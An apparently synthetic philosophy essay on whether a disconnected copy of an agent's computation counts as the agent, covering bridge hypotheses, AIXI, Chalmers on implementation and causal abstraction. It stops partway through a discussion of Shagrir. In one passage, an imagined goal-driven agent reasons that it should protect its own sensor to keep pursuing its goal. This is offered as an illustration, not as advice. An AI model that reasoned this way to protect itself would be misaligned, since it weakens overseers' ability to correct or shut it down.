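# Does a copy of an agent's computation cut off from its sensors and actuators count as the agent?

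## What does it mean to ask whether a cut-off copy is the agent?

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that takes in information, forms expectations from it and acts on them. The information arrives as a sequence, called the percept stream, in the agent's own format, such as coloured patches, sounds or 0s and 1s. A real agent runs on a brain or a chip that is part of the world it studies, though many formal models place the agent outside that world and let it learn about the world only through its percept stream. The world may also contain other things that closely resemble the agent, such as a backup, a simulation, or a duplicate circuit on a workbench with its camera and motors unplugged. An agent that wants to know where in the world it is, or what will happen to it next, has to settle which of these things count as itself.

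A cut-off copy is hard to classify because it has the agent's inner workings, but it receives nothing the agent senses and its outputs don't affect what the agent's actions affect. Under some theories of computation, only the inner workings matter, so the copy counts as the agent. Under others, what a computation is depends partly on its surroundings, so the copy may not count. Theories of how an agent should learn about a world that contains it are also relevant, because they require the agent to have beliefs that link its own percepts and actions to particular physical things.

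### Cai and the tiles

In *Building Phenomenological Bridges*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, Rob Bensinger (2013) gives a small example of such beliefs, based on notes by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. An imaginary agent called Cai sees four coloured patches at each moment. So far it has seen cyan, yellow, yellow, magenta; then cyan, yellow, yellow, yellow; then cyan, yellow, cyan, magenta; and then cyan, yellow, yellow, yellow again. It has to predict the next set.

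Cai starts with some assumptions. It takes itself to live in a closed 3x3 grid of tiles, each of them white, black or gray, which change from moment to moment under fixed laws. It takes itself to be the black tile in the middle. The laws have no diagonal effects, so only the four tiles beside Cai can affect it directly, and Cai supposes that its four patches show those tiles in the order south, west, north, east. (Talk of what Cai "believes" is shorthand, as Bensinger notes: Cai weighs predictions and picks actions as though it believed these things.)

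A description of the tiles and their laws contains no colours. It is a physical hypothesis, a claim about the world made without reference to the agent's point of view. Cai cannot predict anything about the next patch from it alone, and must add a claim connecting tiles with colours. Such a claim is a bridge hypothesis, an uncertain, revisable claim that links the agent's percepts, thoughts or actions to items in a physical hypothesis.

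Cai can match the colors to the tiles in more than one way. The difficulty is the northern patch, which goes from yellow to cyan and back to yellow over the last three sets. On Bensinger's Hypothesis A, cyan always means a black tile, yellow a white one and magenta a gray one. The northern tile must then have turned from white to black and back, and Cai needs fairly intricate laws to explain this. Neighbouring gray and white tiles swap shades, except that a white tile with a white tile on one side and a gray one on the other turns black, and a black tile between two white ones turns white, unless it touches a third white one. Hypothesis B needs only the law that neighbouring gray and white tiles swap shades, but it also needs an odd bridge, on which a gray tile looks cyan from the north and magenta from every other direction.

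Both hypotheses reproduce all sixteen patches, but they make different predictions about what comes next. Cai can simplify its physics by making its bridge more complex, or the reverse, and Bensinger takes each option to its extreme. With a complicated enough bridge, Cai could hold that the universe is a single apricot whose atoms each connect separately to some elaborate experience. If it insisted on the simplest possible bridge, it would conclude that the world consists of objects shaped exactly like its own mental states. So Cai has to weigh the plausibility of bridge hypotheses as well as physical ones, and revise them as it sees more colours. Whether reproducing the percept stream is enough evidence for a bridge is a hard problem, and it is most acute for Solomonoff induction, a formal scheme that favours simple explanations of a data sequence.

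### Bridges to causes and bridges to hardware

Hypotheses A and B both connect Cai's colour percepts to outside causes, the tiles around it. Both also treat Cai as one black tile, but a tile with three possible shades cannot do the reasoning that Cai does. Bensinger concludes that either Cai's computation takes place outside the grid or the grid has much finer structure than Cai supposes. To find itself in its own picture of the world, Cai also needs bridges from its percepts to the hardware it runs on.

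Even an agent that knows its hardware well remains uncertain about these bridges. Bensinger imagines an AI that has decoded its visual field into bits, looked at its own transistors under a microscope and found that each carries either a positive or a negative voltage. It still has to work out whether a positive voltage goes with the 1s it perceives or with the 0s. Bridges can also link a decision to the movement that follows it, and some are claims of identity instead of causation (this percept just *is* that voltage). An agent can also use internal data. If it senses how much memory it is using, it learns that the universe contains a copy of it with at least that much memory.

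*Bridge Collapse* (Bensinger, 2014), a sequel, examines what goes wrong without hardware bridges. It considers a standard model, due to the AI theorist Marcus Hutter, in which agent and environment are two abstract machines that print bits onto each other's input tapes. The model has only one bridge, which is fixed so that the agent perceives whatever bit the environment prints. An agent that thinks of itself this way can form excellent hypotheses about which bits will arrive next, but it has no hypothesis in which the environment rewrites its memory or crushes it, because neither event is a bit on the tape.

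Bensinger then gives Cai a sensor on its left side, a motor on its right, and nothing above or below, so an anvil can land on Cai without passing any sensor. If Cai's bridges link its colours only to outside causes, it may well expect the colours to continue after the anvil flattens it. If Cai also has a bridge from its colours to the tile that does its sensing, it can expect them to stop. Bensinger supposes that Cai wants as many gray tiles as possible, so Cai can then reason that it should protect the sensor, because it would make fewer of them if it were blind. A later essay in the series, *The Problem with AIXI*, describes the same gap for memory. AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent, can correctly predict the readings of a sensor pointed at the cells that store its memories, but none of its hypotheses include the possibility that damage to those cells would corrupt what it remembers.

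The opposite gap is just as bad. Suppose an agent knew that a high voltage on a certain wire was its percept 1 but had no view about what outside the wire causes the voltage. Its percepts would then be evidence only about its wiring. An agent that models itself as part of the world needs bridges from its percepts both to the things they are percepts of and to whatever has them.

In *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?* (2014), Bensinger doubts that even a complete physics, one that covered the agent too, would make bridge hypotheses unnecessary. He argues that learning requires a process that delivers data, another that the data change, and something that connects the two. Without data, Cai would be "just a floating array of static world-models", and without the connection it would collect colours and throw them away. The only possible exception he named was updateless decision theory, whose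 agents do not revise hypotheses at all, and he did not claim to understand it well enough to judge. The discussion beneath the essay adds a requirement that matters for a copy on a workbench. If an agent can die or lose consciousness, a full bridge hypothesis must also cover the physical states that go with no percept.

### Running a computation, and two senses of "wide"

An agent uses its bridges, among other things, to rule out possible worlds. *Naturalized induction* (Oesterheld, 2017), named after the problem of learning about a world one is part of, gives a simple example. An agent considers five possible worlds, each with a probability of one fifth, and then makes an observation. Two of the worlds contain no agents, and a third contains agents but none who makes that observation. The probabilities of these three worlds drop to zero, and those of the other two rise to one half each.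 The update is easy to calculate once we know which worlds contain the agent, but Oesterheld's point is that nobody has a general method for deciding that. A world of bare rocks clearly doesn't contain the agent, but if a world's only candidate is a disconnected duplicate of the agent's circuit, whether to rule that world out depends on whether the duplicate counts as the agent.

The question is hard partly because it is unclear what it means for a physical system to run, or implement, a computation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* (2010) starts from the simplest account, on which a system implements a computation if we can map its physical states onto the computation's states so that the physical changes mirror the computational ones. This account is too easy to satisfy. Suppose a rock in the morning sun warms one degree at a time. If we map its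 first and third temperatures to 0 and its second and fourth to 1, then on this account the rock implements a NOT gate that takes its own output as input and goes 0, 1, 0, 1. Most philosophers therefore require more, typically that the system would also have made the right transitions in circumstances that never arose, but they disagree about what the extra conditions should be. Oesterheld suspects that no objective fact settles whether a given process runs a given algorithm. Kosoy and Appel are more hopeful, and hold in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* that a mathematical construction can determine which computations the physical universe executes.

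Among those who think there is a fact of the matter, some hold a narrow account, on which what a system computes depends only on what lies inside its boundary. Others hold a wide account, which can mean either of two claims. The first is that parts of the computation can lie outside the boundary. When someone multiplies two long numbers with pencil and paper, for example, the partial results stay on the page, and one can argue that the page does some of the calculating. The second is that the whole computation lies inside the boundary, but relations to outside things determine which computation it is. Similarly, a perfect forgery of a banknote matches the genuine note in every detail of paper and ink, but only the genuine note is money, because of where it came from.

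Cutting off the copy has a different effect under each of the two claims. If the light sensor or a notepad is part of the agent's computation, a copy without it is missing a part, like a calculator without one of its chips. If outside relations only determine which computation is being performed, the copy has all its parts but may be performing a different computation.

### The parity agent in five versions

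An agent small enough to write out in full makes it possible to test these accounts. The parity agent has one bit of state, receives one percept bit at each tick of a clock and puts out one action bit. Its rule is

new state = old state XOR percept, and action = new state,

where XOR gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they are the same. A percept of 1 therefore flips the state and a percept of 0 leaves it alone, so that an agent that began in state 0 is in state 1 exactly when it has received an odd number of 1s. Starting from state 0, the percepts 1, 1, 0, 1 take it through the states 1, 0, 0, 1, and its actions are the same four bits.

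In its ordinary setting, the agent receives percepts from a light sensor, which sends 1 when a lamp is lit, and sends actions to a motor, which turns when it receives a 1. The lamp was on, on, off, on, and the motor turned at the first and last ticks. Even here the agent faces a small version of Cai's predicament. Its percepts fit a world where the lamp was on, on, off, on and the sensor sends 1 for light, but they fit equally well a world where the lamp was off, off, on, off and the sensor sends 1 for darkness. These are rival bridges to an outside cause. The agent's hardware bridge might be that percept 1 is a high voltage on the percept line and state 1 is a charge on a particular capacitor.

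There are five versions to compare.

- The **coupled agent** is the one just described, with its lamp, sensor and motor.
- The **cut-off agent** is a duplicate of the same circuit on a bench. A clamp holds its percept line at 0, and its motor line runs to nothing.
- The **fed agent** is also a duplicate on a bench with its motor line loose, but a punched tape supplies 1, 1, 0, 1 to its percept line. The circuit is live and applies its rule to each bit. The tape owes nothing to any lamp.
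- The **replayed agent** has no working rule. A playback device sets the state bit to 1, then 0, then 0, then 1, from a recording of the coupled agent.
- The **simulated agent** exists inside a computer simulation that also contains a simulated lamp, which goes on, on, off, on, and a simulated motor.

The last column of the table gives the states that would have followed if the third percept had been 1 and everything else had stayed the same.

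| Version | Percept bits | States | Where the action bits go | States if the third percept had been 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coupled | 1, 1, 0, 1 from a lamp | 1, 0, 0, 1 | a motor | 1, 0, 1, 0 |
| Cut-off | 0, 0, 0, 0 from a clamp | 0, 0, 0, 0 | nowhere | 0, 0, 1, 1 |
| Fed | 1, 1, 0, 1 from a tape | 1, 0, 0, 1 | nowhere | 1, 0, 1, 0 |
| Replayed | none in use | 1, 0, 0, 1 | nowhere | 1, 0, 0, 1 |
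| Simulated | 1, 1, 0, 1 from a simulated lamp | 1, 0, 0, 1 | a simulated motor | 1, 0, 1, 0 |

The cut-off copy has the agent's machinery but does not go through the same states as the connected agent, though the phrase "a copy of the agent's computation without its sensors" can suggest that it does. With the percept line at 0, the new state always equals the old one, so a copy that starts at 0 stays at 0. A more complex agent, such as a brain, would not freeze when its inputs stopped, because its parts drive one another, but its states would still diverge from those of its connected twin. Keeping the two in step requires either supplying the same inputs, as the tape does, or imposing the states from outside, as the playback device does, and each of these changes the case being considered.

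The cut-off copy goes through the states 0, 0, 0, 0. The coupled agent would have gone through the same states if the lamp had stayed dark for four ticks.

### Three questions in one

The question "Is the copy the agent?" combines three questions that the five versions separate: whether the copy runs the agent's computation, whether it receives the agent's percepts, and whether its outputs have the same effects as the agent's actions.

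Whether the copy runs the agent's computation is a question about implementation. The cut-off agent applies the XOR rule as faithfully as the coupled one. The last column of the table shows that a 1 on the line would have flipped its state. The replayed agent has the right states, but it would have had them whatever the percepts were. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) argues that a system can reproduce an abstract machine's *trace*, the sequence of states it passes through on one run, without implementing the machine. On that view, the cut-off agent is a better candidate for running the computation than the replayed agent, even though its sequence of states is wrong. Chalmers was answering Hilary Putnam, who had argued that any ordinary open system, such as a rock, implements every finite machine of this kind. *Counterfactuals cannot count* (Bishop, 2002)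 defends a weaker claim against Chalmers, that every open system at least implements the trace over a limited stretch of time. If a trace were enough, the replayed agent would count as running the computation, but on Bishop's claim so would any open system, including a rock, for a limited time.

Whether the copy receives the agent's percepts depends on which bridge one uses. Under the hardware bridge, a percept is a voltage on the percept line, so the fed agent receives exactly the coupled agent's percepts, and the cut-off agent receives four 0s. Under the bridge to outside causes, a percept is a report on a lamp, and neither the fed agent nor the cut-off agent receives any. The cut-off agent is the more puzzling case because a low voltage, which darkness produces in the coupled agent, might on the bench be a percept of darkness or no percept at all. A bridge hypothesis has to choose between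 these, which gives some support to the demand that it cover the absence of percepts. The agent cannot settle the question from its stream, because 1, 1, 0, 1 is the same whether the bits come from a lamp, a tape or a simulated lamp, and 0, 0, 0, 0 is the same whether they come from a clamp or a dark room.

The fed agent puts the right bits on its motor line at the right ticks, but no motor turns. Whether it acts as the coupled agent does depends on whether an action is the bit or the turning of the motor. Either way, matching outputs would not show that two systems run the same computation. Oesterheld gives the example of merge sort and insertion sort, which return the same answer for every input but reach it by different steps. The simulated agent is also hard to classify, because its action bits do turn a motor in the only world it has access to. An agent that cannot rule out that its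 own lamp and motor are simulated cannot justifiably reject a copy because the copy's motor is not real.

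## Must a system that runs the agent's computation have the agent's inputs and outputs?

Whether a copy runs the agent's computation depends on what a physical system has to do to run a computation. Chalmers has worked out the narrow answer in the most detail. In *On implementing a computation* (1994), he gives a short version: causes and effects inside the system have to follow the same pattern as the formal steps of the computation. He applied a longer version to a case much like the cut-off agent, a person who can neither sense nor move.

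### From a sequence to a rule

The simplest machines in this account are finite-state automata (FSAs), which have a finite list of states and a table that gives the next state for each. Usually many physical states map to the same formal state, as when every voltage above some threshold counts as a 1.

Putnam argued that if the mapping only has to fit what actually occurred, even a rock can run an automaton. He took an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B, and a rock between 12:00 and 12:07. Outside influences keep changing the rock, so it is never in the same total state twice. Putnam could therefore let "a" stand for whatever states the rock was in during the first, third, fifth and seventh minutes, and "b" for its states during the other three. The rock then went through the sequence abababa, as the automaton's table requires.

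Chalmers replies that Putnam's mapping describes only what the rock actually does over seven minutes. To implement a computation, a system must satisfy strong conditionals: if it were in state a, however it got there, it would go into state b. The rock fails this requirement because it might have gone from a into a different state if its surroundings had been slightly different. A computation's state table also usually includes transitions that don't occur on a particular run, such as one from C to D, and Putnam's mapping gives no reason to think that anything in the rock would follow them.

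For a machine with inputs and outputs, the mapping has to cover those too. The table now has entries of the form (S, I) → (S′, O), where S is the old state, I the input, S′ the new state and O the output. A physical system implements the machine if, for every entry, being in a physical state that maps to S while receiving an input that maps to I would reliably cause it to enter a state that maps to S′ and produce an output that maps to O.

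The parity agent's table has four entries. The last column shows when the coupled agent used each one as it received 1, 1, 0, 1.

| Old state | Percept | New state | Action | Used at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | tick 3 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | ticks 1 and 4 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | never |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | tick 2 |

The mapping for the coupled agent is its hardware bridge plus the motor line, where a high voltage is action 1. But the coupled agent never used the third entry. Suppose a fault drains the charge on the capacitor, which is state 1, whenever the percept is 0. The faulty circuit would also have gone through states 1, 0, 0, 1 and turned the motor at the same ticks, so a record of the run would not reveal the fault. But it would implement a different machine, one that goes into state 1 only when the old state is 0 and the percept is 1. So even for the coupled agent, the claim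 that it runs the XOR rule depends partly on how it would have behaved in a case that did not occur.

### A clock, a dial and a strip of paper

Requiring strong conditionals does not rule out trivial implementations if the machine has no inputs. Chalmers proves that any system with a clock and a dial implements every inputless finite-state automaton. A clock is a part that reliably passes through a series of distinct states whatever happens around it. A dial is a part with many settings that stays wherever someone puts it. Most physical objects contain a dial, since even marks on a rock can serve as one.

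The proof is short. Write [i, j] for the condition in which the clock is at its ith state and the dial is at setting j. Map [1, 1] to the machine's starting state, [2, 1] to the state that the table puts next, and so on. If some formal states have not come up by the end, map [1, 2] to one of them and follow its successors in the same way with the dial at 2. Carry on until no formal states remain. Every strong conditional now holds, because a system at [i, j] would reliably go to [i+1, j], which the mapping has already matched with the right successor. (The clock must never run out of new states, or the last one has no successor.)

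The trick works because each state in an inputless FSA has only one possible successor. The transition table is therefore just a few sequences without branches, each ending in a loop, and a clock can reproduce any of them. In an FSA with inputs, the next state also depends on the input, but a clock does the same thing whatever the input is.

Requiring the right inputs and outputs still makes it too easy for a system to implement an FSA. If a system records every input it receives, has a dial, and produces outputs that depend on its inputs in the right way, it implements every FSA with those input-output dependencies. Chalmers compares a machine that always outputs 0 with one that tests whether each input is prime and then outputs 0 regardless. With a record and a dial added, the first machine implements the second. He finds this counterintuitive and concludes that FSAs are the wrong formalism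 for describing minds.

The parity agent shows how the loophole affects copies on a bench. If we leave the outputs out of the agent's table because the copy's motor line runs to nothing, a strip of paper on which a pen writes down each percept would implement what remains. We can map every strip with an odd number of 1s to state 1 and every other strip to state 0. Writing a 1 then changes the state and writing a 0 doesn't, so all four transitions hold, even though the paper does no adding and the mapping supplies the parity. If we keep the outputs in the table, the strip fails because it produces no action bits. The bits on a loose motor line are therefore part of the evidence that a copy runs the agent's rule, even though they have no further effects.

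### Machines whose states have parts

To close the loophole, Chalmers turns to combinatorial-state automata (CSAs). The state of a CSA is a list, [S¹, S², ..., Sⁿ], and each component has a rule that determines its next value from the whole current list and the inputs. A physical system implements a CSA if we can divide it into parts, one for each component, and map each part's physical states to its component's values, and the system's inputs and outputs to the CSA's, so that the system would reliably make every transition the CSA specifies. Each part must also occupy a distinct physical region.

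Without the rule that components must lie in different regions, the list structure would be only a matter of description. Anyone could take a system whose states have no parts, group the states in which "component 2" ought to have the value 1, and say that component 2 has that value whenever the system is in one of those states. If the components have to lie in different places, we can ask what would happen if one changed and the others stayed the same.

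An arbitrary object has practically no chance of passing this test. Chalmers (2012), in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, considers a machine with 1,000 components that can each take ten values. Its table has at least 10^1000 entries, and the object must satisfy every entry. The recording trick does not help in practice, because each component would have to store the earlier values of all the others. A system with three components would triple in size at every step, and after 100 steps it would be about 5 × 10^47 times larger. Chalmers admits that such a system is logically possible and that his definition wrongly counts it as an implementation. He suggests adding a condition about uniform mechanisms or causal relevance, but leaves the details open.

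A CSA can be hard to implement even without inputs, because its components provide the branching that inputs provide in an FSA. If one neuron had been in a different state, whether others changed too would have depended on the state of the rest. A clock and a dial cannot reproduce this branching. But the difficulty comes from having many components, and the parity agent has only one. A one-component CSA is just an FSA, so a few of the results below are less secure for the parity agent than they would be for a brain.

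### A person with no working senses

Chalmers himself raises an objection to the idea that a mind depends on running a machine with inputs and outputs. Someone who is blind, deaf and paralysed can clearly have a mind, yet seems to have no inputs or outputs. Chalmers gives two answers to this objection.

His first answer is that the person does implement a machine with inputs, if we count stimulation of the optic nerve or the visual cortex as the input instead of light at the eye. If the cortex received a signal, the person's inner state would change in all the usual ways. It just receives none, or receives the same "null" input all the time. He says this "simply moves the boundary inward", and we can treat outputs similarly.

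The cut-off agent is in the same position. The clamp gives it the same input at every tick, so it uses only the first entry in its table, but its state would still flip if its percept line went high. Whether it implements the full parity rule depends on where we draw the system's boundary. It does if the boundary runs between the clamp and the circuit.

| Where the boundary runs | What counts as an input | What the cut-off agent implements |
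|---|---|---|
| Between the clamp and the circuit | a voltage on the percept line | the parity rule |
| Outside the clamp, at the plug where a sensor would go | a voltage at the plug | a rule that keeps the old state whatever arrives |
| Around the clamp and the circuit, with no plug | nothing | two states, each of which follows itself |

On the last row, the copy is one of the inputless machines that a clock and a dial implement. It is itself a dial, because it stays in whatever state someone puts it in, as a scratched rock does. The copy is physically the same on all three rows.

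For the paralysed person, the inner boundary seems right because most of us think that the brain, rather than the eye, does the thinking. But to say that the coupled agent and its cut-off copy run the same computation, we have to describe both of them, not just the copy, from the percept line inward. If we describe the coupled agent as a machine whose input is light at the sensor, the copy does not implement that machine, because it has no sensor. The coupled agent satisfies both descriptions, since its circuit implements one machine and its circuit and sensor together implement another. Chalmers accepts that a physical object has no single computation that counts as "the" one it performs. Whether it implements a particular computation is an objective matter, but an agent that asks whether a copy runs *its* computation has to say which one it means, and Chalmers's definition does not determine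 which.

Chalmers's second answer is that the person may implement a CSA that has no inputs at all. This avoids having to decide where a missing signal would have arrived. A brain whose senses have failed still contains billions of parts whose states depend on one another, and he suggests that the person has a mind because of that structure.

For the cut-off agent, the second answer gives a different verdict from the first. The state bit alone leaves too little structure, so count the percept line as a second component, and suppose that it holds each percept until the next tick. The copy's components are then [percept, state], and its rule is

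[P, S] → [0, S XOR P].

If someone briefly forced the line to 1, the state would flip at the next tick and the clamp would return the line to 0. So the copy implements this two-component machine, which has no inputs. The coupled agent does not, because its percept line takes whatever value the lamp gives it instead of returning to 0 after every tick.

The same holds for brains. A sighted person's next brain state depends partly on signals from the eyes, so a table that gives the next state from the present one alone will not be reliably true of that person. We could restrict the table to moments when no signal arrives, but "no signal" would then be one of the possible inputs, and we would be back at the first answer. This doesn't undermine Chalmers's use of the second answer, since he only wants to show that the paralysed person has a mind, and different computations might be enough for that.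 But it matters for an agent looking for itself, because on the second answer the copy runs a computation that is sufficient for a mind, if it is complex enough, but that the agent need not be running. The first answer avoids this problem, since the copy and the agent run the same computation with different inputs.

### The five versions tested

With the boundary at the percept line and the motor line, the strong conditionals sort the five versions as follows.

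| Version | Entries used on the run | Would all four entries hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Coupled | three | yes |
| Cut-off | one | yes |
| Fed | three | yes |
| Replayed | none | no |
| Simulated | three | yes, if the program works out the state from the percept |

The definition doesn't specify where an input comes from, so the fed agent satisfies it as easily as the coupled one. The fed agent also keeps much of its structure if we extend the boundary to include the tape. Each position on the tape is then a component, and a different bit in the third position would have changed the third state. The clamp has no such positions to vary, so the cut-off agent loses much more structure when we extend the boundary to include it.

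Only the replayed agent clearly fails to run the agent's computation. When the coupled agent received its second percept, it was in state 1 and went to state 0. If it had been in state 0, it would have gone to state 1. The playback device would have set the bit to 0 in both cases. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) similarly distinguishes an implementation, in which intervening on the mechanisms makes systematic differences to later states, from a system that merely passes through a sequence of states and can only be mapped onto the computation afterwards. Chalmers writes that a videotape of his life could go through the same sequence of states as he did but would not be a cognitive system, because cognition requires that things could have gone differently.

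Tim Maudlin argued in 1989 that cutting a connection a system is not using could not change or remove its conscious experience, and he concluded that cognition is not based on computation. The faulty parity circuit raises the same problem, since its fault made no difference on the run but changed which machine the circuit implements. Chalmers replies only that conditionals about what a system would do in other circumstances are part of what a computation is, and that Maudlin's argument needs separate treatment. This reply settles what "implements" means in his account, but it does not show that an agent should care about unused connections when it decides which things are itself.

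The simulated agent passes if the simulation stores the lamp's state and calculates each new state from it, because changing the memory cell for the third percept would then change the cells for the states that follow. A program that only displayed a stored list of states would fail, as the playback device does. Chalmers argues that a well-designed simulation of a mind would have a mind, because it would share the mind's causal topology, the pattern of causal dependence among the parts, whatever they are made of. He calls properties that survive every change that preserves this pattern "organizational invariants". Flying isn't one, because an aeroplane can sit on the ground with all its causal connections intact, and being a hurricane isn't one, because a hurricane needs wind. On this view, the computer really runs the parity rule but only simulates the lamp, so it gives no light.

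The rule about distinct regions causes some trouble for the many computers that use virtual memory. Virtual memory moves data around as space becomes free, so the simulated state bit may move to a different cell from one tick to the next. Chalmers concedes that his rule may be too strict here. He suggests either loosening it or proceeding in two stages, where the computer implements a more complex machine, with pointers that keep track of each value, and that machine stands in a purely mathematical relation to the simpler one. Neither proposal is worked out, but a theory that excluded the simulated agent because of how the computer manages memory would be hard to defend.

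### What the surroundings contribute

Chalmers accepts that some mental properties depend on a person's surroundings as well as on internal organisation. A person who knows that it is raining no longer knows this if moved somewhere dry, even if nothing inside the person changes. The same may be true of belief, if what a belief is about depends on the believer's surroundings. Causal topology fixes only the internal contribution to such properties, the same contribution that a brain makes. In a note added in 2011, Chalmers went further and said that if cognitive processes include every state that is about something, computation alone cannot explain them all.

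After the fourth tick, the coupled agent and the fed agent are both in state 1. The coupled agent's state correctly reports that its lamp has been on an odd number of times. The fed agent has no lamp for its state to be right or wrong about. On this account, the two agents run the same computation, and their reports differ because their surroundings differ. This fits the two kinds of bridge hypothesis quite well, since a bridge from percepts to voltages concerns the part that Chalmers's definition covers, and a bridge from percepts to lamps concerns the part that he assigns to the environment.

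The exception also limits what his argument can show about a copy. He argues that two systems with the same causal topology share their mental properties, apart from those that depend on the environment. He lists moving a system in space among the changes that preserve its topology, so two copies in different rooms would have the same topology. But it does not follow that they are one agent, any more than two people with the same height and opinions are one person. If being a particular agent includes receiving a particular lamp's signals, then being that agent, like flying and unlike thinking, depends on more than causal topology.

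### Is the machine's table enough?

Miłkowski (2011), in *Beyond Formal Structure*, accepts that implementation is a matter of causal structure, but argues that Chalmers pays too little attention to what is implemented. Chalmers says that we can redescribe any computing device as a CSA. Miłkowski objects that this redescription loses the physical differences between formally equivalent devices. His example is a small machine of steel and rubber that reads a T or an F on a paper tape and changes it to the other letter. If its reading head is worn, it tears the paper and no symbol appears. We can tell from the machine's table that the computation has gone wrong, but we cannot use the table to predict the tear.

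He adds that an old Macintosh and a modern laptop that emulates one may run the same program, but only the laptop can fail because its emulator breaks. Psychologists also infer which mental process is occurring from how long people take to answer a question, and a table of transitions doesn't include timing. So Miłkowski wants a full account of an implementation to include both an abstract specification and a blueprint of the mechanism. The blueprint covers the parts, what they are made of, how they interact, and the mechanism's wider context, such as the missile that an embedded computer controls.

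This affects the five versions because the simulated agent no longer has everything the coupled agent has. A capacitor can leak, but a simulated capacitor leaks only if someone programmed it to. A defender of Chalmers could answer that both agents still run the XOR rule, and that Miłkowski has described how the rule is realised. I think this answer works if the question is only whether the rule is running. It works less well for an agent that has to plan, because Cai needed a bridge to its hardware to foresee what an anvil would do to it, and the table leaves out the ways hardware fails.

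Miłkowski also makes inputs and outputs part of computation. On his view a computational process transforms an incoming stream of information into an outgoing one, and an implementation needs a causal link between the two. The replayed agent has no such link. The fed agent has one, since the bits on the tape cause the bits on the motor line. The cut-off agent is less clear. Miłkowski requires that whatever carries information be capable of at least two states, because a signal that could not have been different removes no uncertainty. The percept line can take two voltages, but not while it is clamped, so whether it meets this requirement depends on whether the clamp falls inside the system's boundary. His contextual level is a further problem for every copy on a bench, since none of them has the coupled agent's setting, though how far a mechanism's setting and purpose determine what it computes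 needs separate argument.

### Inputs in the theory of causal abstraction

Recent work on neural networks has given the idea of mirrored causal structure a more exact form. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe both the physical system and the computation as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a mechanism that gives its value from the values of others. To intervene on a variable is to replace its mechanism, in the simplest case with a constant. The low-level model L implements the high-level model H if we can translate values and interventions from one to the other so that

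τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i)).

Here i is an intervention on the physical system, ω(i) is the matching intervention on the computation, and τ translates the physical outcome into the computation's terms. We should get the same answer whether we intervene on the physical system and translate the result, or translate the intervention and run the computation.

Inputs are part of what a system implements on this account. The paper's example is a circuit that takes four input bits and checks whether the first two match, whether the last two match, and whether those two answers agree. The inputs are variables like any others. Their mechanisms set them to 0 by default, and an intervention sets any other value. The translation has to reach every value of every input variable, so the test covers all the inputs the circuit could receive, including those it never does.

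The default circuit is thus in much the same position as the cut-off agent. We can write the parity agent as a causal model with a separate percept variable and state variable for each tick. In the cut-off agent, the clamp sets each percept variable to 0. An intervention overrides the clamp, so we can count the clamp as part of the copy and still ask what a 1 on the percept line would do. This removes one difficulty about the boundary, though someone still has to decide that the percept variable represents the line and not the plug. In the replayed agent, the recording sets the state variables and no percept variable affects them, so intervening on the third percept changes nothing and the replayed agent fails the test.

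Causal abstraction also relaxes the rule about distinct regions. Geiger and colleagues studied a neural network that had learned to judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, meaning that both pairs match or both differ. They could not match the steps of the algorithm to separate groups of neurons. They could do so once they rotated the activation space of a hidden layer, which let a variable be a direction across many neurons. Under a strict rule about regions, this network would not count as running the algorithm, and a copy of an agent that ran on a trained network might well store its states in the same overlapping way.

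This approach requires someone to specify which translations are allowed. Geiger and colleagues show that if very permissive translations are allowed, a circuit with no separate part for comparing the last two bits can still count as implementing the algorithm that compares them. They tie the choice of translations to what makes a good explanation, and leave it partly open. The choice hardly matters for an exact duplicate of the parity agent, because the obvious translation works, but it does matter for a copy that somebody has redesigned, compressed or simulated.

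They explicitly assume that the inputs and outputs already stand for something, such as shapes or facial expressions, and ask only how the variables in between come to have meaning. Their test can therefore show that the percept line affects the agent's states in the right way, but it treats a 1 from the lamp and a 1 from the tape alike. If what a percept is about helps to determine which computation is running, the agent fed by the tape could pass the test under every intervention and still be running a different computation.

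## Can the same inner workings compute different things in different surroundings?

On Chalmers's definition, one physical system can implement many computations at once. The philosopher Oron Shagrir, in *Computation, implementation, cognition*, argues that this is a bigger problem than Chalmers allows, because two of those computations can be equally complex and use the same voltages at the same moment. In that case, a full description of an agent's circuit would not determine which rule the circuit computes. A complete copy of the circuit on a bench could then fail to compute the agent's rule.

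### One device, two truth tables

Shagrir's example is a device with two input wires and one output wire. Voltages on the wires are low (0 to 2.5 volts), middle (2.5 to 5) or high (5 to 10). The output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and middle otherwise.

To treat the device as a logic gate, we have to say which voltages count as 0 and which as 1. We could set the threshold at 5 volts, so that low and middle both count as 0, or at 2.5 volts, so that middle and high both count as 1.

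| Inputs (in either order) | Output | Cut at 5 volts | Cut at 2.5 volts |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| low, middle | middle | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| middle, middle | middle | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| low, high | middle | 0, 1 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| middle, high | middle | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |

Under each cut, a given pair of input bits always produces the same output, so the first cut yields the truth table for AND and the second yields the one for OR.

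| Input bits | AND (cut at 5 volts) | OR (cut at 2.5 volts) |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each symbol here covers one unbroken range of voltages, and the range is the same on every wire, so this case differs from Putnam's rock example. The strong conditionals also hold, since the device would give the listed output for any pair of inputs.

Shagrir adds a second gate to answer the possible objection that such a device only lets us swap every AND in a machine for an OR. The second gate's output is high if both inputs are high, low if at least one is low, and middle otherwise, so it is an AND gate at both the 5-volt and 2.5-volt cuts. A chain of four gates that alternates the two kinds, starting with the second, performs AND four times at the 5-volt cut, but AND, OR, AND, OR at the 2.5-volt cut. He concludes that we could build a machine that implements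 a very complex automaton and also a different one with as many gates and as much memory.

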